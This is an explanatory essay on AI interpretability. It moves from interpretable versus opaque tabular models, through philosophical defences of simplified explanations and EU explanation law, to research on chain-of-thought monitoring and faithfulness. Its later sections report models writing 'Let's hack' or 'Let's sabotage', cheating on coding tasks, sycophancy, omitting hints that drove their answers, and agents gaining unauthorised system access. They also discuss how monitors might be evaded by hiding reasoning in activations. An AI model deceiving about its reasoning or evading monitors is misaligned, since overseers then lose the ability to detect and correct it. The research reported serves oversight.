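The main interpretable competitor in recent studies is the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Each contribution can follow any curve, and a reader can inspect the whole model as a set of graphs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a leading version from Microsoft Research, the explainable boosting machine. Additive models do lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on complicated interactions between features, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out.

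Interpretable models lose very little in many applications. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with a range of opaque models on health survey data. In one comparison, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, while two kinds of boosted trees, a neural network and TabICL, a large network for tabular data, scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

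But *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a "real accuracy cost" to using an interpretable model. The black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Predictors built from explanations of the black box were nearly as accurate as the black box itself. The study concludes that an accurate black box with good explanations can be a sound choice, though it does not claim to have settled the matter. It also warns about surrogates, because an easy mistake in reading LIME's output reversed every explanation, and the researchers caught it only during development.

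The accuracy lost also depends on which readable model an analyst tries. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best. For yes-or-no predictions, the methods had no stable ranking, so someone who gives up after trying one may overestimate how much accuracy readable models lose. Methods that aim for very compact models also took much longer to train.

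Opaque models rank highest on leaderboards. When *TabArena* (2025) launched a running comparison of methods for tabular data, tuned neural networks and boosted trees took the top places. By November 2026 the leaders included tabular foundation models, which are networks that developers train in advance for use on new tables. According to *TabAbax* (2026), one of them, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its comparisons with 98 other methods across 51 datasets. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex networks had not made real progress on many noisy problems and couldn't, a claim that now looks too strong.

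A win rate can exaggerate practical differences, though, because a method that is always slightly better wins every time. TabArena has another measure, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines for each dataset as

improvability = (method's error − lowest error) ÷ method's error

This averaged 6.4% across the datasets for the top method at launch and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular in 2026. Neither figure measures how much worse a good interpretable model performs than the leading methods.

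Some researchers are trying to make the new networks partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified TabICL to show users how much weight each known case receives in a prediction. On 55 datasets, the readable versions came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable version without visible weights, and within about half a point of the best TabICL variant. But a network still determines which cases count as similar, and how it does so remains opaque.

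All these comparisons assume that people understand the readable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of two public policy problems that tested this assumption. The study measured explainability partly by whether people could predict a model's output or identify its most important feature. The supposedly interpretable models had no inherent advantage, and there was no direct trade-off between explainability and accuracy. One possible reason is that more information about a model confused people. This weakens Rudin's case in one respect, because a model that fits on a page may be open to inspection and still be hard to use.

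Rudin has proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model ranges from none to enough to be worth debating, and buyers can't weigh that loss unless someone has measured it.

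### Accuracy or interpretability in medicine

Even a small loss of accuracy may matter in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London has said that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients offset the risk. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues similarly about AI in general that people can trust a system whose behaviour they have tested, as doctors trust electrocardiogram machines. Shen adds that a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one.

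Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that patients benefit only from what doctors do with a system's advice. Experts often reject good advice from algorithms, especially when they find the algorithm opaque or have seen it make a mistake. Suppose doctors alone make the right diagnosis 80% of the time. A black box is right 92% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases, so 86% of diagnoses are right. An interpretable system is right 90% of the time and doctors follow it in 90% of cases, so 89% of diagnoses are right, and patients do better with the less accurate system.

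With different numbers the black box would do better, so the dispute depends on how doctors behave. Hatherley and colleagues support their case with research on how people respond to algorithms, rather than a trial comparing patients' health under the two kinds of system. The policy study also gives some reason to doubt that doctors would understand the readable system better. On the other hand, Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that picked up the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. Such a network can look accurate in testing and fail at a hospital with different equipment.

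The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to preferring simpler models without evidence of a compensating benefit, and Hatherley and colleagues object to preferring more accurate ones without evidence that accuracy improves patients' health. They agree that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits to medicine.

### Images and language

Rudin's case is much weaker for data that doesn't come in tables. She accepts that enormously complex networks dominate image recognition and language processing, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those tasks. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so chance does not limit how accurate a model can be, and the Rashomon set (the models that are about as accurate as the best one) may be small.

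Crook and colleagues offer another reason. A column labelled "age" is meaningful on its own, but a single pixel is not, and people have never managed to write down the features they use to recognise a face or follow a sentence. Researchers spent decades designing such features by hand, but networks that learned their own features eventually performed better. Crook and colleagues infer that images and language contain patterns too complex for simple models to learn.

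For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of typical examples. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from, and the comparisons determine the answer. But the comparisons are only the last stage of an otherwise ordinary network, so a reader learns which parts the network treats as similar but not why. Concept bottlenecks and sparse networks, which have few connections, are other attempts to make part of a network readable.

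Language is an even harder case. Crook and colleagues suggest that language models became fluent because larger ones could learn subtle dependencies in text that are hard to state simply. If so, a model that fit on an index card would have to leave out most of what makes a chatbot work.

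## The view that a good explanation may simplify

Any human-readable account of a large network will leave things out and probably get some things wrong. Several philosophers think this matters less than it seems, because physicists and biologists routinely explain the world with models they know to be false, and people learn a great deal from them. The philosopher Will Fleisher extends this defence to post-hoc explanations of AI systems in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022).

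### False models in science

The standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic balls that take up almost no space and never attract one another, though, as the philosopher Catherine Elgin points out, no such molecules exist.

For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 1 bar. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, gives a figure within half a percent of that. In a quarter-litre container at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 100 bar and the van der Waals equation only about 62.

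The ideal gas law is false of every real gas and badly wrong about some. It still shows that pressure depends on temperature, volume and the amount of gas, and that the attraction between molecules hardly matters under ordinary conditions. A more accurate equation makes that last fact harder to see. Physicists can also check that fact. Sullivan (2024) notes in *SIDEs* that they can keep adding terms to the equation to represent the molecules more accurately, and that each added term contributes vanishingly little.

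Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation, and it goes further than omission. The London Underground map, for example, omits the streets, but it also shows winding tunnels as straight lines.

Some idealisations even misrepresent things that matter. Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, discusses a model of vampire bats, which must feed every night and which regurgitate blood for others that found none. The model explains how this sharing could have evolved. It treats sharing as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run, and it assumes that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. Finite numbers and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, but including them would obscure the effect of returning favours. Potochnik concludes that an idealisation "can be radically untrue but nonetheless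 facilitate understanding." Other philosophers reply that the false parts are merely convenient and that all the understanding comes from the true parts, but on either view a person can learn something true from a false model.

But people can also learn something false from a simplification. Sullivan's example is a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to trace nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It later dropped the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms, which distorted the comparison people wanted the model for.

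### Fleisher's argument

Fleisher is answering critics of surrogates such as Rudin. He puts what he considers the strongest version of their argument roughly like this:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the model it explains.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations don't provide much understanding.

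Fleisher accepts both claims about surrogates and agrees with Rudin that some mismatch is unavoidable. But he argues that these two faults don't prevent understanding, because the gas law has them too.

Fleisher's case depends on his account of understanding. He holds that a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in which changing one thing, while holding others fixed, changes another. The pattern may hold only under certain conditions and have exceptions. "For applicants like you, less debt means a better score" describes such a pattern, and someone who grasps it can work out how paying off a loan would affect their score. Understanding also comes in degrees, so an incomplete explanation can still be worth having.

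Anyone can invent a simple, false model, so Fleisher needs a way to tell idealisations from mistakes. He looks for three benefits that good idealisations provide, and finds all of them in LIME, which fits a linear surrogate around a single case. LIME makes the model's behaviour simple enough to follow. It shows what made no difference, for example by greying out the parts of a photograph that didn't affect the label. It also directs attention to patterns that people care about by ignoring others that are equally real. Fleisher treats these benefits as evidence, not proof, and only when the surrogate also predicts the model's behaviour well.

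LIME does the last two of these things in a way that raises a difficulty. Fleisher says that an idealisation can indicate what to ignore by being flagrantly false. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so they read a law that leaves out attraction as a sign that attraction can be neglected. But a loan applicant who sees no bar for "savings" on a chart has no reason to think that the chart is simplified. The missing bar might mean that savings had no effect, or that they would have had a large effect if she had saved much more, since LIME examines only small changes. Fleisher acknowledges that the features LIME treats as unimportant are unimportant only for similar cases, but the applicant can't tell this from the chart.

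He argues that nothing in principle prevents post-hoc explanations from providing understanding, but concedes that successful uses may be rare at the moment. Different methods often disagree about which features mattered most in the same decision, and some are easy to fool. He adds that scientists can also understand bats and the climate only through imperfect models, and that surrogates should meet the same standards of evidence.

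### Do surrogates pass the test?

Sullivan replies that Fleisher shows what these methods aim to do, but not that they succeed. She proposes testing them as a physicist would test the gas law, by checking that the surrogate distorts only what makes no difference. One test is whether the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input. Another is whether the model's output stays the same without the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.

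Suppose a surrogate attributes a refusal to debt and late payments, and treats the other thirty-eight facts on the form as irrelevant. This explanation passes the removal test only if the network still outputs a refusal no matter which combination of those facts is removed. There are about 275 billion combinations, so in practice a tester can only try a sample. The tester must also decide what "removing" a fact means, because the network expects a value in every field.

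In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that carried out this test. She cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method's outputs approached 85% agreement with the model's, and LIME often did worse. She also cites researchers who deliberately built classifiers whose most important feature was missing from LIME and SHAP explanations. She concludes that these methods often fail as idealisations and probably distort relevant details as well as irrelevant ones.

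That conclusion is somewhat stronger than her evidence supports. The gas law would also fail a test that required the right answer for every input, as the squeezed carbon dioxide shows. A fairer test would cover only the range in which a surrogate is supposed to work. The rigged classifiers show that someone can deceive on purpose, but not that explanations of ordinary models usually mislead. Sullivan is still right that the burden of proof lies with whoever offers the explanation. Scientists accept the gas law because measurements support it, whereas the only reason to accept a surrogate that nobody has checked is that it is simple.

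She also suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond, each for what it does best. This would make deception harder, since attacks designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting results, and research suggests that several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who are auditing a model.

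### Who decides what matters

Whether a distortion is harmless depends on what the explanation is for, so someone has to decide its purpose first. Fleisher argues that the interests of the people involved determine which patterns an explanation should show. For example, he argues that LIME is right to concentrate on small changes, because it is more useful for an applicant to learn that a slightly higher income would help than that a drastic change in her loans would.

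But he counts several groups as involved, including developers, the organisations that use a system and the people it judges, and their interests can conflict. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and any one of three changes would have reversed the decision: €4,000 more income, €2,000 less debt, or a different postcode. The bank writes that a higher income or less debt would have made the difference. This is true, and the applicant can act on it, but because the bank leaves out the postcode, she doesn't find out that it would have lent the same money to someone with the same finances a few streets away.

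Sullivan uses the term "explanation hacking" for choosing whichever explanation people will find agreeable. When this makes an unfair system look fair, researchers call it fairwashing. Explanation hacking is possible because there are usually many ways to simplify a complicated decision. Even if a surrogate passed every technical test, an organisation could still choose which of the surrogate's results to report.

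Fleisher holds that an organisation owes people the moral reasons for how it treats them, and that a stated reason counts only if it drove the decision. This rules out the crudest distortion, where a bank fails an applicant by blaming income when income played no part. The rule is less helpful when the bank gives only the most presentable of several real causes.

Sullivan would separate two purposes that such letters tend to mix, explaining why the system decided as it did and advising the applicant on how to get a different result. If race or sex had the greatest effect on a decision, an honest explanation must mention it, but mentioning it isn't useful advice because the applicant can't change it. Leaving it out is acceptable only if the letter is clearly presented as advice. She and a co-author have suggested calling such messages recommendations.

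### Readers who don't know the limits

According to Sullivan, the gas law works as an idealisation mainly because its users generally know enough physics to see where it is false. Most people who receive explanations of AI decisions know little about how the systems work. An applicant who reads that debt was the main factor can't tell whether this explanation comes from a surrogate model that fits her case well, or whether it would still be true if her income doubled.

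Fleisher's partial answer is that LIME warns its user when the surrogate fits the model poorly. But that user is normally an engineer or a bank employee, so somebody has to pass the warning on to the applicant. The engineer is arguably better off than a biologist, because she can query the model freely to find where the surrogate is inaccurate, while the applicant usually has one letter and no access to the model.

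Sullivan therefore wants researchers to ask readers what they think an explanation is for and where it stops applying, and to count it as a success only if readers recognise its limited scope. Part of this practical problem may be easy to fix. An explanation could include a short sentence such as "This holds for changes of up to about €5,000 in your income", so that the applicant knows where it stops applying, as a physicist already does with the gas law.

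### From the model to the world

A good explanation of a model may still give little information about the subject the model was trained on. Sullivan distinguishes how an explanation represents a model from how the model represents the world. LIME's explanation of the faulty classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow was accurate and useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the classifier, but it contained no information about wolves.

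In earlier work, Sullivan called the missing knowledge "link uncertainty", meaning that nobody knows how the parts of a model correspond to features of the world. A doctor may learn that a network based its diagnosis on a patch in the lower left lung, but only medical evidence can show whether such patches indicate disease. Fleisher agrees that this uncertainty makes AI systems more opaque, but doubts that removing it would be enough. He thinks the features that networks track are probably complex and may look arbitrary to people even after someone identifies them.

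The gap also affects everyday advice. Suppose a refused applicant is told that the network would have approved her with €4,000 more income and everything else unchanged. She changes jobs to earn it, which resets her years with her current employer to zero, and the network refuses her again because it counts those years too. The explanation was right about the network but left out how facts depend on one another in real life. Sullivan reports that most methods for generating such advice don't try to represent those dependencies.

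Fleisher's defence is therefore strongest for explanations of why a system produced a particular output. It gives less support to the hope that a simplified explanation will convey what the system has learned about medicine or lending, because that requires evidence from outside the model.

### What the law requires

European courts have had to decide how far an explanation may simplify. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second Austrian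 court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

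The ruling allows a company to simplify its explanation but not to invent one. A formula would be complete and accurate, but it wouldn't meet the Court's standard because the customer couldn't follow it. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of some other procedure. It is less clear whether a surrogate would be acceptable, since it describes a procedure the company didn't use, though that procedure may behave in almost the same way. The company can avoid this problem by running the real system again with different data and reporting how the result changes.

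The company still chooses which changes to report, but the Court requires the explanation to enable the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. A selection that hid her best grounds for a challenge would seem to fail that requirement, although she might have trouble discovering the omission. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

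The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the systems on the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and education. People can use it if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's "main elements", so the wording allows details to be left out. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so people in the Austrian customer's position would still rely on the GDPR.

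Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. The right depends on the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 without changing the date for Article 86. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally cover systems that were already on the market only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

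The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) warns in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the right to explanation could become a pure formality without official guidelines. It wants explanations to help people recognise when an organisation has broken the law, for example by using biased data or failing to provide effective human oversight. A simplified model of the computation, however faithful, would not reveal a lack of oversight, because that is a fact about the organisation running the system.

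## The view that readable reasoning is where the work is done

A chain of thought can be part of a model's computation, whereas a surrogate model or a letter to a loan applicant describes a computation done elsewhere. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this text serves as the model's working memory on hard problems. Reading it would then be like reading the notes someone makes during a long calculation, with no translation needed. The co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, writing as individuals.

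The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls such text in a sense "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of statements in ordinary language, unlike activations.

### Why long calculations need written steps

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Information moves up from one layer to the next and from earlier words to later ones, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it out and then reads it as input.

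Suppose a model has to start with 3 and repeatedly square the number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,081. The first eight squarings go like this:

3 → 9 → 81 → 75 → 220 → 836 → 570 → 600 → 27

For example, 81 squared is 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 75. No step can start until the previous one has finished. If the model has four layers and each can do one squaring, it can reach 220 without writing anything. To go further, it can write "220", read it back and do four more squarings to reach 27. A hundred squarings would take 25 written numbers.

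Many long calculations are not like this. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, which makes three rounds. A million numbers need only 20 rounds. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for repeated squaring when the divisor is enormous and its factors are secret. (1,081 is just 23 × 47, so a shortcut does exist in the small example.)

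Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything that can be computed with T elementary logic operations. Without written steps, it can solve only problems that break down into a fixed number of parallel rounds. They also trained transformers on three tasks that researchers believe to be serial, including repeated squaring. Models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their steps needed only a few.

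*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that written reasoning steps add little to the range of problems a transformer can solve if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but considerably more if it grows in proportion to that length. For an input of 1,000 words, that is roughly the difference between 10 steps and 1,000.

These theorems show what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but not that training will find those weights or that people will be able to understand the written steps. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could give words private meanings. They think current models mostly don't, because training on human text teaches them to use words roughly as people do.

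*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models have solved complex problems while writing only dots, which seems to count against this view. The survey attributes the result to the extra pass through the model's layers that each added token (a word or piece of a word) provides. Dots can give a model more room for parallel work, but they can't replace the written numbers in a long serial calculation. A dot looks the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry an intermediate result such as 220 back to the first layer.

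### Measuring serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a measurement. They break a model's computation into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and look for the longest chain in which each operation must wait for the one before it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain that doesn't pass through anything readable. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculated that

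opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, the limit is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the hidden chain. But each token the model writes can begin a new chain, so a thousand written tokens allow a total chain of over 11 million operations.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used slightly different counting rules and found that no open model with written reasoning had a depth above 17,000. Depth has also grown slowly in recent years, because developers have mostly given models more written reasoning instead. Feeding a model's activations back into it without turning them into words would multiply its depth by the number of rounds. The assumption of a fixed stack of layers is already somewhat in doubt, since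 Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design.

The measure gives little indication of how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. A single addition counts as an operation, and nobody knows how many additions make up a thought. The limit also applies only to the length of hidden reasoning, while a model can do a vast amount of work in parallel.

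### What a model must write and what it tends to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model must write down from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. A model may write "Dallas is in Texas" before it names Austin as the state capital, but Anthropic's experiment showed that Claude can make that connection inside its layers. A model that doesn't need the sentence could omit it, or write something false, and still give the right answer. The four-layer model can't give the right answer without writing 220.

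Monitoring can still catch misbehaviour that a model tends to write about but doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. They don't know how often monitoring succeeded because the model needed to write its reasoning down. The tendency to write it down could disappear, for example if developers penalise long reasoning or models learn that someone is reading.

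A separate question is whether the text fed into the answer or only justified an answer the model had already reached. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes checking this by cutting the reasoning short or altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If someone changes 220 to 221 halfway through the squaring example, a model that relies on its notes will finish at 284 instead of 27. A changed answer doesn't prove that the writing was necessary, because a model may rely on text it could have done without. It also doesn't prove that the model wrote down everything that mattered.

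### Experiments with harder tasks

If the working-memory argument is right, written reasoning should become more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Emmons's team chose tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning, and found that the models struggled to do them without a monitor detecting the behaviour it was checking for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that the text was interpretable, though they expect a model trained specifically to evade monitoring would eventually succeed.

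*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a similar study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave three models maths questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, and others took work to decode, such as one that gave it as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how often each model could decode each clue without writing anything.

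METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors.

The result depends on the standard used to judge the chain of thought. In METR's example of an acceptable one, the model says it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then correctly works through the rest of the clue's sum. This chain of thought shows all the arithmetic but gives a false account of where the arithmetic came from. When METR's standard instead required models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even for complex clues.

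METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether there had been one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was so easy that the model didn't need to write about it, so that need can't fully explain the result. Perhaps a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when no real solution precedes it, which would make this kind of misbehaviour unusually easy to spot. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues consistently, and this may have made them mention the clues more often.

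In a second study, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons and other colleagues had an AI judge score reasoning on difficult tasks. Four models scored above 99% for legibility. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored above 99% for coverage, meaning its text contained the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. These scores show that the text was readable and sufficient, but a well-written rationalisation could score just as highly.

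### OpenAI's tests of monitoring

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers a wider range of behaviour, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They measure how well a monitor, itself a language model, can infer facts about another model's behaviour. In some evaluations, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor looks for evidence that the change affected the model. In others, experts list the few ways to solve a problem and the monitor identifies which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

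The suite's score is called g-mean², which in its basic form is

g-mean² = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model with more time to reason could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power for each answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". These comparisons are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once.

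The reasoning was much less informative in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This fits the working-memory argument, since agreeing with someone probably takes little serial reasoning.

OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped monitors that could read the model's new reasoning, but it helped less when they saw only the new answer. OpenAI concluded that models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user but revealed more in their reasoning. A model's reasoning may therefore be better evidence of what it did than an explanation written on request.

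### What supporters recommend

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well others can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning has become harder to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, goes further in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It advises companies, other things being equal, to prefer designs that need written text for serial reasoning, at least until researchers can read activations equally well.

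Supporters of this view don't want developers to demand attractive explanations. They value the text because the model wrote it to solve a problem, and they worry that rewarding its appearance would make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. The Forum advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", and it declines to recommend publishing them, because publication would create pressure to clean them up. On this point, supporters agree with people who think that requiring readable explanations distorts what AI systems know.

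O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not come at the expense of "scrutability". They begin with incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A readable record could help investigators of such incidents tell a misunderstood instruction from a deliberate plan, if it includes the reasoning that led to the agent's actions.

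### What necessary text can leave out

Korbak and colleagues concede that, by their argument, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. The visible part might look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They expect fewer tasks to require written steps as models become able to do more in their activations.

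*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the words in a model's reasoning carry the state of a computation from one step to the next. They also read as English sentences that seem to explain the computation, but they can carry its state without explaining it faithfully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly describe a readable step as a snapshot of part of the computation rather than an account of the whole method. A better monitor can't solve this problem, because reasoning that adds no information beyond the prompt can't help anyone monitor the model, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out.

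Suppose a bank's model must decide whether an applicant can afford a 20-year loan. The calculation has too many sequential steps for the model's layers, so it writes out her income, payments and remaining debt year by year. Before it starts, it chooses a pessimistic forecast of her income because of her postcode. That choice takes very little serial reasoning, so the model can make it without writing anything. The model needed every line of the calculation to reach its decision, and changing a line could change the result, but the postcode never appears in the text.

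## Do models' stated reasons match what produced the answer?

The example of the bank's model, whose explanation leaves out the postcode, is invented, but researchers can set up similar cases. They can't list everything that influenced a model's answer, so they add one influence themselves and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning.

### How a hint experiment works

A typical experiment has four steps:

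1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The score is

mention rate = switches whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

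Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 300 of them. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 120 of those cases, so the mention rate is 40%. The researchers also ask all the questions twice with no hint, and 50 answers switch to the options the hints had suggested. The hint therefore caused only about 250 of the 300 switches, and the model had no reason to mention it in the other 50. The corrected rate is 120 ÷ 250, or 48%.

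The correction matters most when a hint is weak. If only 80 answers had switched, 20 of them with a mention of the hint, the raw rate would be 25% (20 ÷ 80) and the corrected rate would be 67% (20 ÷ 30).

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave two early chatbot models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, prompts with multiple-choice worked examples whose correct answers all had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models often picked that letter for the new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

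The answers in Turpin's experiment depended on a feature of the prompt that did not appear in the reasoning, so the feature seems to have affected the answers by another route. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out the naive view that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

### Reasoning models

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief. METR repeated an earlier version of Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of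 error.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Young asked 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer, which produced 10,276 switches. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each case relied on the hint. By that standard the models acknowledged the hint 70% of the time overall, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. The rate also depended on the kind of hint:

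| What the hint told the model | Share of switches that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Young found that models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Perhaps using a stolen answer key seems more worth mentioning than agreeing with a professor. Young had expected models to be least open about the less obvious hints, such as the metadata. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

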